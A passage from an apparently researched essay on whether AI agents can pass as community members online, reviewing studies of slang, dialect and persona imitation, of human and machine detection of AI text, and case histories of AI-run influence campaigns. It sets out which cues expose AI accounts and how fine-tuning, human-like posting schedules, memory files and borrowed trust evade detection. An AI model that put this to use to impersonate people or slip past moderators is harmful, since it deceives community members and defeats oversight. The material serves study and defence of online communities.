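Models now understand most in-group words if they can see them in use, but they often miss who uses them. Denitto and Savoldi noticed that some otherwise correct definitions left out that a term came from Black or Latino queer communities, or that it was an old insult that members had reclaimed and outsiders should avoid. An agent relying on such a definition could follow conversations containing the word and still use it where no member would.

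### Producing slang

In *How do Language Models Generate Slang*, Wu and Sun (2025) had two 2024 models, GPT-4o and the small Llama 3 8B, invent more than 58,000 slang usages, each with a definition and an example sentence. They compared these with 9,115 entries from the Online Slang Dictionary, which records slang that people use.

People coin new words and give old words new meanings in fairly balanced proportions, but the models strongly preferred to coin. When GPT-4o could choose its own meanings, it built new words from an average of 2.6 parts, compared with 2.0 for people. Its parts fitted the meaning more neatly, while people were more playful. When the models did reuse an existing word, they tended to change its meaning by about the same amount each time, whereas people's changes ranged from slight to large.

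The human entries also dealt heavily with sex, swearing and money, while GPT-4o's definitions tended to be about energy, excitement, laughter and surprise. Wu and Sun suspect that this difference comes from training models not to offend.

It is unclear how much this would matter on a forum. Wu and Sun asked for new slang, but an agent on a forum mostly needs to use slang that already exists. They also relied on measurements alone and did not check whether a reader would notice these habits in a single entry, though a program might detect them across thousands.

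The cheerfulness seems to go beyond invented slang. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models writing in the dialect produced stereotypes about Black Americans' upbringing, and did so in a more positive tone than the human texts used for comparison.

### Too much dialect or too little

The 4chan accounts behind #EndFathersDay used African American English so badly that its speakers noticed. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do the same, using 228 Black Americans who knew the dialect as judges. Participants read the start of an interview answer or a tweet, then a continuation by either the original speaker or a model (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B or Mixtral), without knowing which. The models had instructions to use the dialect and two to five real examples of it.

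The readers rated several statements about each continuation from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings.

| Source of the continuation | Contains features of the dialect | Sounds like a Black American | Sounds like mockery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews: human | 0.18 | 0.39 | −0.88 |
| Interviews: GPT-4o mini | 1.18 | 1.01 | −0.57 |
| Interviews: Llama 3 | 0.86 | 0.85 | −0.46 |
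| Interviews: Mixtral | 0.72 | 0.85 | −0.74 |
| Tweets: human | −0.57 | −0.30 | −0.79 |
| Tweets: GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.79 | −0.57 |
| Tweets: Llama 3 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Tweets: Mixtral | 0.66 | 0.37 | −0.20 |

Sandoval and colleagues had expected the models to do badly, but concluded that the models' dialect was about as authentic as people's. In these ratings it scored as more authentic, much as GPT-4.5 with a persona seemed more human than the actual people did. Llama's tweets were the only ones that readers, on average, found slightly mocking.

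But the human texts were a weak standard for comparison, because readers did not reliably rate them as more Black-sounding than radio interviews in mainstream English. Presumably this was because many of the excerpts contained little dialect. Black Americans often switch between the dialect and mainstream English, and a few lines may show only one of them. Some of the tweets may also have come from people imitating the dialect, which earlier researchers have found to be common on social media.

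Models use more dialect when told to write in it. At worst, the result is crude. Mixtral, for example, respelled "my" as "mah" and "was" as "wuz" throughout an answer about school, and a reader gave the answer the highest possible rating for mockery. Such cases don't show up in the averages, but one might be enough to expose an account.

Models seem to use too little dialect when they decide how much to use. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini continue 100 six-turn excerpts from real conversations. Both models used less of the dialect than the speakers had, and their continuations were rather alike. Gemini used the least dialect, and varied the least, when it reasoned before answering. A model's ability to recognise the dialect did not reliably predict its ability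 to use it.

In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), human judges had to say which of two continuations better kept the writer's way of talking, and whether either piled up dialect features as no real speaker would. A convincing member has to keep the dialect without overdoing it, and the right amount depends on who is talking to whom about what. Neither Sandoval and colleagues nor De Timmerman and colleagues tested a leading model of late 2026, so it is unknown whether those models get it right.

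Native speakers can be fairly generous when judging single sentences written by a model. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), they rated a model's conversions from standard English into dialect 7.97 out of 10 for realism, against 7.62 for an earlier converter. Both scores are for machine text, so it is unclear how real speech would have scored.

### Speaking as a member or as an outsider's idea of one

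The 4chan accounts also failed because they expressed what outsiders imagined Black feminists to think. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested whether models do the same. The study had 3,200 participants. Members of 16 American groups, defined by race, gender, age or disability, answered questions as themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers then told four models to speak as members and measured whether the models' answers were closer to those of members or outsiders.

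Each question gave 24 comparisons, from four models and six measures of similarity. When the models were asked what it is like to belong to a group, their answers as a White person were clearly closer to the outsiders' versions in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The count was 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the pattern held for people with impaired vision and non-binary people and also appeared for women and Generation Z, but mostly not for White people. When asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 talked about not being able to see pictures of the border. A sighted person might expect that answer from a blind person, who would have little reason to give it when sharing opinions on immigration.

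Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson trace the problem to the training text. People rarely state their identity when they write, so a phrase like "a person with impaired vision" is often written by someone without that impairment. When the researchers replaced "Black man" or "Black woman" in the prompts with a name typical of that group, most of the models' answers moved closer to those of Black participants.

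If this explanation is right, online communities should be easier to imitate than demographic groups. Members write most of the text on a forum, so a model trained on the boat restorers' forum has learned from restorers rather than from people talking about them. This is an inference, since the experiment did not include forums.

The models' answers were also less varied than people's. Across 100 answers to the same question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. Turning up the randomness made GPT-4's answers incoherent before they were as varied as people's. This weakness can't be seen in a single account, but fifty accounts running on the same model might express only the same three opinions.

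All four models date from 2023, and two were small. The researchers expect the faults to persist in any model trained mainly to predict web text, but they make no claim about other kinds of training, which developers now use heavily.

### Reacting as the community would

A forum's unwritten rules include how to react to news. Some groups answer an announcement with jokes, others with weary resignation. In *HANDLE WITH CARE* (2026), Wen, Lim and Ma tested whether models can reproduce such differences. They collected 9,947 comments on Covid news in 2020 from 207 Reddit communities (subreddits). Gemini 2.5 Pro and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then wrote one comment on each news post. In one condition, the models were not told which subreddit they were writing for. In another, they were given its name. In a third, they were also given its description of itself and had to reason step by step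 about its values.

GPT-5 labelled the tone of every comment, real and simulated, and the researchers accepted 97% of the labels in a sample they checked. Knowing a community's name greatly improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall picture of the communities, such as which were more negative on average. But it hardly helped either model predict the reaction to a particular piece of news.

| What the model knew | Attitude matched, 2.5 Pro | Attitude matched, 3.1 Pro | Sarcastic comments, 2.5 Pro | Sarcastic comments, 3.1 Pro |
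|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the subreddit | 63% | 59% | 37% | 35% |
| Its name | 62% | 63% | 30% | 28% |
| Name and description, with reasoning | 60% | 62% | 22% | 23% |

About 22% of the real comments were sarcastic. With a description and time to reason, both models came very close to that rate, but their tone matched the members' reactions to a given story no more often than before. They seem to have learned how often members are sarcastic, but not which things they are sarcastic about. Collins would predict roughly this result for someone who has read about a group but never spent time in it.

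Wen and colleagues call this a collapse, but the models had little room to do better on attitude. Even the most popular real comment under each post matched the community's attitude only 68% of the time, because members disagree with one another. The gap was wider on a measure of how closely changes in attitude from one post to the next followed the community's. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a correlation of 0.34 when it was given the name, compared with 0.57 for the top comments.

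The effect also seemed to vary by community. With the name, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the tone better in 95 subreddits and worse in 75. This split may be mostly luck, since each subreddit contributed only about eleven posts. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in seven.

More importantly, the models were never shown members' earlier comments. They had at most a name and a description, while a newcomer can read a few hundred comments before writing one. Nobody asked members whether the simulated comments seemed out of place. This matters because an ordinary member's comment can also differ from the five most popular replies.

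### Keeping up as words change

Outdated slang is probably not a reliable sign of a machine. A model's training data end on some date, but research suggests that human members also stop keeping up with their community's language. In 2013, Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues studied how language changed in two communities of beer reviewers. According to *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of the field, they found that members first move towards the community's language and later stop adapting. *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, a blog post about the research, says this happens about a third of the way through a member's stay, whether that stay lasts one year or ten.

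Someone who stays in a community for nine years would thus stop picking up new words after about three, and by the end would have missed six years of new slang. That member could sound much like a model whose training data are six years old. Old slang from a new account is more unusual, because newcomers normally learn the current words. But a veteran who lost a password and opened a new account would also use old slang.

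*All Who Wander* (2015) found that people active in many communities kept moving closer to each community's choice of words. Those who later left a community imitated its language better than those who stayed. Sounding exactly like the group is therefore weak evidence of being attached to it, even among humans.

How far a model falls behind depends on how quickly a community's vocabulary changes. Wang, Underwood and Sun tracked 3,965 terms across 54 subreddits in comments from 2008 to 2018. They give no typical speed, but outside events could make a term common very quickly. When the mobile game Clash Royale introduced a two-against-two mode in March 2017, use of "2v2" on its subreddit rose sharply and then levelled off. A model trained the month before would have missed this change.

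Members with many contacts in the community started using a term sooner after first seeing it, while those who linked otherwise separate parts of the community took longer. Because members adopt terms at different speeds, an account can be somewhat behind and still look like a normal member. Terms that came up across many different topics gained fewer new users in the following month, perhaps because their meaning was harder to pin down. However, the study covers only terms that eventually entered a glossary, and short-lived jokes may come and go much faster.

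An agent that can read the forum doesn't have to rely on its training data, which won't include new words at first. Many Incels words were effectively missing from Llama 3.3's training data, but the model could usually work out what they meant from ten posts. A current model could probably learn most new terms the same way soon after members begin to use them. Learning when a member would choose to use them may take longer.

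### A test with the latest posts

The evidence so far suggests that models handle vocabulary well, but it is much less clear on dialect and reactions. Most of it comes from small or older models, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are no longer among the strongest. Few studies had insiders judge the results, and the Zurich team did not ask community members about its fine-tuned model.

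A better test would run in several forums whose members had agreed to it. Regulars, current models and human outsiders who had spent a few weeks reading the forum would reply to the same new threads. Each model would write one set of replies with access to everything posted up to that day, and another with only an archive ending a year earlier. Other regulars would judge each reply without knowing who wrote it. Some threads should contain recent slang, and others should follow sudden news, so researchers could see which skill failed.

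If half the replies were genuine, regulars who were only guessing would get about 45% to 55% of 400 independent judgements right, 19 times out of 20. A score of 60% would show that they could tell some difference. The difference in scores between a model's two sets of replies would show how much reading the latest posts helps it.

If regulars could identify the models and the human readers about equally well, the result would support Collins. If they could identify only the models, the problem would be how models write, which the next release might fix. If they could tell neither from a fellow member, language would no longer help regulars spot outsiders in those forums, at least from single replies.

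## Whether text still gives a model away

Until someone runs such a test, most of the evidence on whether a model's posts stand out comes from readers outside the community and from classifiers, which are programs trained to tell human text from machine text. Both can be almost perfect on some texts and no better than chance on others. Their accuracy depends a lot on how long the text is and how much exposure they have had to the model that wrote it.

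### What readers notice

In *The Collective Turing Test*, 203 people saw pairs of Reddit discussions of the same post side by side and had to pick the real one. The real discussions dated from December 2023. In the other version, GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B, both from 2024, had replaced each comment in place with one of about the same length. The models had instructions to behave like Reddit users, but no personas. Across 1,205 comparisons in May 2025, participants mistook the machine-written thread for the real one 39% of the time. They chose correctly in 66% of the comparisons with GPT-4o and 56% of those with Llama 3.

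Longer threads did not clearly help people detect models. People did best with eight comments and were close to guessing with sixteen, perhaps because they stopped reading carefully. Only the eight-comment threads differed significantly from single comments, so this pattern may be due to chance.

The researchers also asked participants how they had decided, and analysed the answers of the 58 who had got at least 80% right. Most mentioned style, saying that the machine's comments were too formal or polite and lacked the sarcasm, slang and swearing of real Reddit threads. Some noticed that the simulated users agreed with one another too readily or told no personal stories. About one in seven complained about the length of the comments, although it matched that of the real ones. The researchers suspect that the models used the same number of words to say less.

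These 58 people may not have been unusually good judges. Each participant made about six choices, so scoring 80% meant getting at least five right. If all 203 participants had the same 61% chance of choosing correctly each time, about 50 would still have scored that well. The cues they listed are therefore closer to what ordinary readers believe they noticed than to expert methods. A lack of personal stories is also a poor way to spot an account with a persona, since the Zurich accounts often claimed a personal history.

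Readers did no better when a model had only edited a person's text. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026), 214 LinkedIn users each saw four posts written before 2020, one in its original form and three reworked by Claude Sonnet 4.6 or the small Gemma 3 4B. Their verdicts were right 49% of the time. When unsure, they tended to assume that a human had written the post, which lowered their score because three of the four posts were altered. Recognising such editing would not reveal an impostor, since real members also edit their posts with models.

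Some readers detect AI text far more accurately than this. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, paid nine people to judge whether magazine and newspaper articles were written by a human or an AI. Half of the articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro, all released in 2024. The four readers who rarely or never used AI for writing were confident in their judgments, but they labeled 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI-written. The other five frequently used AI for writing, and their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles.

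They looked mostly at word choice, and also at whether sentences followed a formula, whether quotations sounded like speech and whether the article contained anything surprising. Forum comments usually contain no quotations, so readers can rarely use that clue there. The average article length in each batch was between about 625 and 815 words, and Russell and colleagues explicitly make no claim about social media posts.

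Russell and colleagues selected the five readers for their accuracy, so they were not typical heavy users of AI either. One had excelled in a pilot study. The researchers then tested ten more people who edited and wrote with AI, starting with five articles that had fooled most of the pilot readers, and only four qualified. A forum with a few such people among its regulars might spot AI text well in long posts, but it can't assume that everyone who uses a chatbot every day is as accurate.

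### Two answers from classifiers

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) tested nine models that anyone can download. The models wrote one-sentence replies to messages from X (formerly Twitter), Bluesky and Reddit, imitating particular users. For each model, the researchers trained a classifier to tell its replies from an equal number of human ones, then tested the classifier on replies it had not seen.

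At first the classifiers were right at least 85% of the time. After the researchers adapted the models to each platform in several ways, the classifiers were still right about 70% to 80% of the time. The adapted models used hashtags and emojis much as people did, but their emotional tone still didn't match people's, and their replies remained less toxic, which supports what the Reddit readers said about politeness. The models imitated users of X best and those of Reddit's politics forum worst.

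Pagan and colleagues conclude that even the most advanced systems can still be reliably distinguished from people. Their experiment can't support so broad a claim, because eight of the nine models they tested were small and the ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, dates from 2024.

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, came to almost the opposite conclusion. They had GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two small Llama models write posts for X on eleven controversial topics, such as abortion and Brexit, before and after fine-tuning. They compared these with 11,000 human posts from before March 2022, and also asked 250 people to judge GPT-4o's posts. The table shows how often each kind of judge was right about GPT-4o. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

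| Judge | Ordinary GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on posts by the same version | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

As in the Reddit experiment, the readers were poor at recognizing text from ordinary GPT-4o, and after the model was fine-tuned they did barely better than chance. The commercial detector was excellent at identifying the ordinary model's text but useless once the model was fine-tuned.

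### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. Pagan and colleagues always gave the classifier examples from the model it had to detect. When Dawkins and colleagues did the same for fine-tuned GPT-4o, they got 72%, which is within the other study's range. With such examples, both teams could detect an adapted model about three times in four.

Dawkins and colleagues then tested a classifier without that advantage. Trained on ordinary GPT-4o's posts, it was right about the fine-tuned version only 50.5% of the time. They also report that examples from closely related models are a poor substitute for examples from the model itself. For GPT-4o this seems too pessimistic, since a classifier trained on a version fine-tuned on less of the same material still scored 69%. But moderators would rarely have such a version to learn from, because the people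 who run secret accounts have no reason to publish their models.

Which result applies to a forum depends on whether it already has confirmed examples. A platform that has confirmed that dozens of accounts belong to one operator can train a classifier on their posts and look for similar accounts, as Pagan and colleagues did, but a moderator who is unsure about one new account has no such examples to train on.

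Ready-made detectors have a similar weakness on Reddit. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) tested two of them on comments. One could reliably detect only GPT-4o, and the other could also detect Claude Sonnet 4. According to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), classifiers can score near the top of a standard test and then fail on text about a different subject or from a different model. They seem to learn quirks of the test's texts that other machine-written texts may not share.

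Model size explains some of the remaining difference. Dawkins and colleagues trained classifiers on examples of text from fine-tuned models. The classifiers were right 84% of the time about the smallest Llama, 80% about the next larger one, 74% about GPT-4o mini and 72% about GPT-4o. Most of the models in Pagan and colleagues' study were about the size of the second Llama. However, Llama 3.1 70B was no harder to detect than models a ninth of its size, so something other than size may explain GPT-4o's result.

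The tasks also differed. Dawkins and colleagues had their models express a given opinion in a standalone post, while Pagan and colleagues had theirs reply to someone as a particular person would. The tone is presumably easier to get wrong in a reply, because people are often rude when they answer strangers about politics, and a model trained to be helpful usually isn't.

A third study, *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (Münker, Schwager and colleagues, 2026), had Qwen3 8B, a small open model from 2025, reply to political posts on X in English and German. A classifier then labelled each reply as written by a person, the model as released, or a fine-tuned version of it. The table gives the classifier's scores out of 100, on a measure that penalises both replies missed from a class and replies wrongly put in it. Guessing would score about 33.

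| Source of the reply | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Model as released | 80 | 83 |
| Fine-tuned model | 64 | 69 |
| People | 65 | 67 |

Fine-tuning made even a small model's replies harder to detect, so the kind of task cannot be the whole explanation. But the classifier, which had seen examples from both versions, still did much better than guessing. It scored low on people, presumably because it confused people with the fine-tuned model. On a forum, that mistake would mean suspecting real members.

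The studies still disagree about the effect of fine-tuning. It made all four of Dawkins and colleagues' models harder to detect, and Münker and colleagues saw the same with theirs, but it made some of Pagan and colleagues' models easier to detect. Pagan and colleagues had already adapted their models in other ways, so fine-tuning may have added less. None of the three studies tested this explanation.

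### Newer models as detectors

Most of these classifiers and readers judged text from models from 2025 or earlier, and better models have come out since. Detectors have also improved, partly because the newest models are good at detecting AI text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave 72 language models a text and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. GPT-4o (2024) was right about who had written the prose 55% of the time, GPT-5.2 (2025) 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) 94%.

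In a larger test, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 English texts written by people. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but no detector did so for more than 35% of texts by models from eight other developers.

This seems to completely reverse the earlier results, but the texts were again long, averaging 751 words. They included essays, reviews, news articles and stories. Many forum comments are a sentence or two long. It is unclear how well Gemini 4 Carbon would do on thirty words from a model fine-tuned on the forum's own posts.

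Accounts that write at length are probably easier to detect. A moderator could have collected an average of about 10,000 words from each Zurich account, and a detector from late 2026 might well have recognised the ordinary models behind most of them.

The same study tested whether models could recognise individuals by their writing. Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 69% of comments by Redditors who had posted more than 500 times in the past year, without searching the web or seeing other samples of their writing. Such a model might detect when a well-known regular no longer sounds like themselves, for instance because somebody has bought the account. It would not help with newcomers, since Opus 5.5 identified none of the accounts that had no earlier activity in the subreddit. Grant and MacLeod's judges had the same limitation. Pseudonymous members also have good reason not to want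 moderators running this kind of check.

### Judging an account by many posts

Moderators can usually look at more than one post before they decide. Suppose a judge is right about any single post 75% of the time, roughly like a classifier with examples to learn from, and that the judge's errors are independent. If the judge assesses five posts from an account and goes with the majority verdict, that verdict will be right about 90% of the time. With eleven posts, the figure rises to about 97%.

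Pooling verdicts across posts helps much less when each verdict is weak. Readers were right about fine-tuned GPT-4o 54% of the time. At that rate, a majority vote over a hundred posts, with ties settled by a coin toss, would be right only about 79% of the time. Reaching 97% would take more than 500 posts, and many real members never write that many.

Errors about posts from the same account are correlated. The same model writes all of an AI account's posts, usually with the same instructions and often about the same subjects, so a detector that overlooks the model's habits in one post will probably overlook them in the next. False alarms also recur, because a judge who takes formality for a sign of AI will keep misjudging a member who always writes formal, careful prose.

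A detector might recognise three AI accounts in four from a habit that appears in all of their posts, and never recognise the fourth. It would be right about 75% of posts, but reading more posts from the same account would not improve its accuracy. In a milder case, it might still average 75%, but be right about 96% of the posts from half of the accounts and 54% of the posts from the other half. A majority vote over eleven posts would then be right about 80% of the time, compared with 97% if the detector had a 75% chance of being right about each post, independently of the others.

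*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how well pooling works. The researchers trained classifiers on posts by two open models imitating real users of Reddit and the messaging service Telegram. A classifier's score is how often it rates a random machine post as more machine-like than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One classifier scored 0.96 on new posts by the same two models and 0.72 on posts by Twitter bots, which were not in its training data.

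When the researchers averaged the classifier's scores over twenty posts from each Twitter account, the result rose to about 0.97. This large improvement suggests that moderators should look at an account's history whenever they can. But if the scores had followed a bell curve and the errors had been independent, the result should have reached about 0.995. The classifier ranked a human above a bot in about six of every 200 comparisons, rather than the one expected under those assumptions.

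The bots were also easy to detect, because they were accounts collected in 2023 that had already revealed they were automated, for example by posting a chatbot's standard refusal.

Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that classifiers that do well on such bots may struggle with more advanced ones. Their best classifier, too, did better on longer posts. For models whose output it had trained on, it scored 0.92 on posts under 50 characters and 0.99 on posts over 150.

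Human judges can have similar blind spots. One of Russell and colleagues' five experts detected at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17% of those by o1-pro. When o1-pro was told to sound human, the same expert detected none of its 30 articles. The expert had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, much as the Finnish judges trusted colloquial Finnish, so reading more articles by o1-pro would only have made the expert more confident in the wrong answer.

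Detectors may also be more likely to mistake some people's writing for AI text. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) tested an old detector, built to recognise GPT-2, on almost 60,000 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of the others. The difference is small, and AI may have written some of the flagged posts, but it is a reason not to treat several flags on one member as independent evidence.

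Asking several people can help where reading more posts does not, if their mistakes have different causes. In Russell and colleagues' study, o1-pro fooled one of five experts, but the other four paid attention to different things and outvoted that expert. A whole community may share the same mistakes, however. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) examines a year of r/RealOrAI, a subreddit whose members vote on whether images and videos are real. Their combined verdicts were right 72% of the time. Over the year, members grew more suspicious and increasingly mistook real pictures for fakes.

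## Whether agents can keep up membership over time

Regulars who have known an account for months can judge it by more than its writing, because they also know what it has posted about its job and family, when it is usually online, and who its friends are. An AI agent can pass with them only if all of this is consistent. AI accounts have posted in real communities since at least 2020, but most did not last long enough to face this test.

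### Early bots that posted too much

In the autumn of 2020, an account called thegentlemetre began using GPT-3, a model OpenAI released that year, to answer questions on AskReddit, a subreddit with more than 30 million users. Some answers won hundreds of upvotes, including one about homeless people living in elevator shafts. According to The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week*, more than a week passed before a user asked how anyone could write so many long, deep posts so quickly. The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) reports that the account was posting about once a minute. Philip Winston, the software engineer who identified the model, thought the writing itself was incredibly good.

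Two years later the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model, on 134.5 million posts from /pol/, the politics board of 4chan, and let it post there as what he called a prank. Users soon noticed something odd about the account, which showed the flag of the Seychelles, but some blamed undercover government officials. The biggest clue, according to The Next Web, was the number of replies with no text. Real users also send these, but usually with an image, which the bot could not post. People became convinced it was a bot because it posted so often, according to The Gradient (2022). Kilcher switched it off after 48 hours.

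Kilcher had been running nine more bots during the second of those two days, and he said most users missed them. Together the bots wrote about 15,000 posts in 24 hours, more than a tenth of everything on the board. That is impressive for 2022, but /pol/ is anonymous, so hardly anyone there has a reputation or a history that others remember, and the bots didn't have to keep a life story consistent. The bot with the unusual flag was presumably easier to follow from thread to thread, and Kilcher said users had wondered about its "somewhat incoherent statements" about itself.

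Yang and Menczer's 2023 paper, *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, described fox8, a network of more than a thousand Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to promote suspicious cryptocurrency and news sites. Some of the accounts exposed the network by posting the chatbot's error messages. Yang and Menczer reported that classifiers of the time could not tell the accounts' text from human writing, but that the way the accounts replied to and retweeted one another made them detectable.

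Most of these mistakes were careless, and later operators have avoided some of them. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* tracks pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X that automate their posts or misrepresent who runs them. These accounts halved their output between 2024 and 2026. More of the pro-Russia accounts now also stop posting for a long stretch each day, as a person would to sleep. A moderator who looks only for accounts that post faster than a human could would miss them.

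### The campaigns of 2026

*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, a New York Times investigation (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), describes the most autonomous operations so far. Iran, China and groups in Israel used open Chinese models to run hundreds of agents on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. American officials told the reporters that these were among the first campaigns in which agents handled every stage, from opening accounts to coordinating posts. The campaigns were crude, and investigators traced the Chinese and Iranian ones to those states.

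The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans and spread memes and attacks on the Republican Party. Nearly 80,000 people followed them, according to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprinted article. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes what appears to be the same network. Meta found it through an internal investigation and removed 35 accounts, which had about 79,400 followers on Instagram. But Meta attributes the work to human operators and says AI generated only some of the content.

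Both descriptions could be right if the agents did most of their work on other platforms, or if Meta could not see what was controlling the accounts. The officials may also have overstated how independent the agents were. Whichever is true, the case is poor evidence that agents can keep up convincing identities without help.

IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, ran one of the Israeli campaigns. Its accounts commented on the coming Israeli election, some for Prime Minister Netanyahu and some against him. A co-founder, Maor Sellek, said the company had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents running on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but an American official said the agents had created thousands of accounts themselves. Only about 1,000 of the purchased accounts worked, and Sellek said the agents had little success in boosting engagement, according to The Jerusalem Post. He called the project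 defensive research, so he had a reason to make it sound harmless. Social media companies and American intelligence became aware of the campaign, but what gave it away is not public.

Several other networks also used AI for much of their work. The first three in the table come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These three used Claude, though not Anthropic's strongest models. The fourth comes from Meta.

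| Network and aim | What AI did | Engagement | How investigators found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency: about 70 fake news sites and over 250 commenting accounts, pushing paying clients' politics | Wrote or rewrote thousands of articles | Little from real people | Sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes |
| Turkish technology company: about 1,000 X accounts, aimed at Malaysian voters | Helped build the system that ran the accounts, rewrote news | Millions of views by the operator's own count, no sign of spread into real communities | Anthropic detected the misuse of Claude |
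| Kenyan marketer: posts praising a minister and attacking the opposition | Wrote posts in batches of 50 | No sign of reaching real people | Tip from OpenAI |
| Israeli influence-for-hire operation: 1,259 Facebook and Instagram accounts | Wrote comments automatically to promote the main accounts | About 248,000 followers on Instagram | Meta's investigation of suspicious activity in the region |

No community members exposed the accounts in these cases by noticing how they talked. Meta says it identified this year's networks through behaviour, technical traces and the connections between accounts, and that even AI has trouble hiding these completely. This supports the view that conduct and connections expose impostors. But Meta's evidence, like the activists' guides to undercover police, covers only the impostors who were caught.

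Anthropic can see a campaign while the operator is still planning it in Claude. No developer can do this with an open model that someone runs on private hardware. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, points out that no company can shut such a system down either. As more operators switch to open models, platforms and communities will have to do more of the detection themselves.

It is unclear how many have switched. Two Six Technologies found no widespread use of agents to open new accounts among the pro-Russia and pro-China networks it followed on X. The number of accounts stayed between about 5,000 and 11,000 for each country throughout the three years, and operators often reused old accounts for new campaigns. These findings suggest that fully automated campaigns were still unusual, but they don't contradict the Times, since the study covered only X and left out Iranian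 and Israeli operations.

Many operators automate some of the work and do the rest themselves. In an operation that Anthropic uncovered in 2025, a commercial service ran more than 100 political personas that interacted with thousands of real accounts. According to Candid.Technology, Claude both wrote the posts and made decisions about timing. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who invented Chinese immigrants and other people based in the US to encourage an influencer to criticise the US. They asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage their interactions. They also had it polish their work reports, which suggests that they were still doing some of the work themselves.

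### Consistent lives and borrowed friends

Some fake personas have contradicted themselves on basic facts. A supposed American called Harlan gave his age as 29 and, a few months later, as 31. Fortune (2024) reports that Graphika, a company that studies online networks, traced him to a Chinese disinformation group known as Spamouflage. Anyone who compares the two profiles can see the inconsistency, but few people make that comparison.

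This mistake should become rarer. In one operation that Anthropic disrupted, agents had long-term memory files containing instructions and approved sources, and an agent could store its own biography the same way. Staying consistent with what other people remember is harder. A regular may recall a joke from last winter or a promise to send someone a spare part, and an agent that never recorded it would have to bluff.

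Building relationships is even harder. The Record describes an Iranian operation that tried to build relationships with people before introducing political messages. It began on X in 2024, spread to Facebook and Instagram in the summer of 2025, and lasted until Meta detected it late that year. Whether people or models ran the personas, this patient approach seems to have gained little on Instagram, where they had about 41,000 followers but minimal engagement from real users. Meta found the network because its accounts acted together and had links to earlier Iranian operations.

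The operation with the memory files impersonated a real activist who already had contacts. Anthropic linked it to an exiled Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin Organization. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, told it in Persian that it was now him, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts through a copy of his account. To Anthropic's knowledge, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The impersonation accounts also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

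This is the best evidence from the 2026 cases that insiders accepted an agent. The targets were the activist's own contacts, some of whom presumably knew him well, and they had good reason to be careful because Iranian dissidents risk arrest. In the Individual Turing Test, older models had failed to convince a volunteer's acquaintances.

But the activist had already made these friends, so the agent didn't have to. A contact who receives a message from a familiar name doesn't normally question whether the same person is writing, whereas the judges in Grant and MacLeod's experiment knew that a switch was coming. Human managers also reviewed the operation's output. Anthropic could see the conversations only from the operators' side, so a contact who grew suspicious and stopped replying would have looked much like one who was busy. The case shows that an agent can use existing trust, which an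 agent that arrives as a stranger would first have to earn.

### Reach and acceptance

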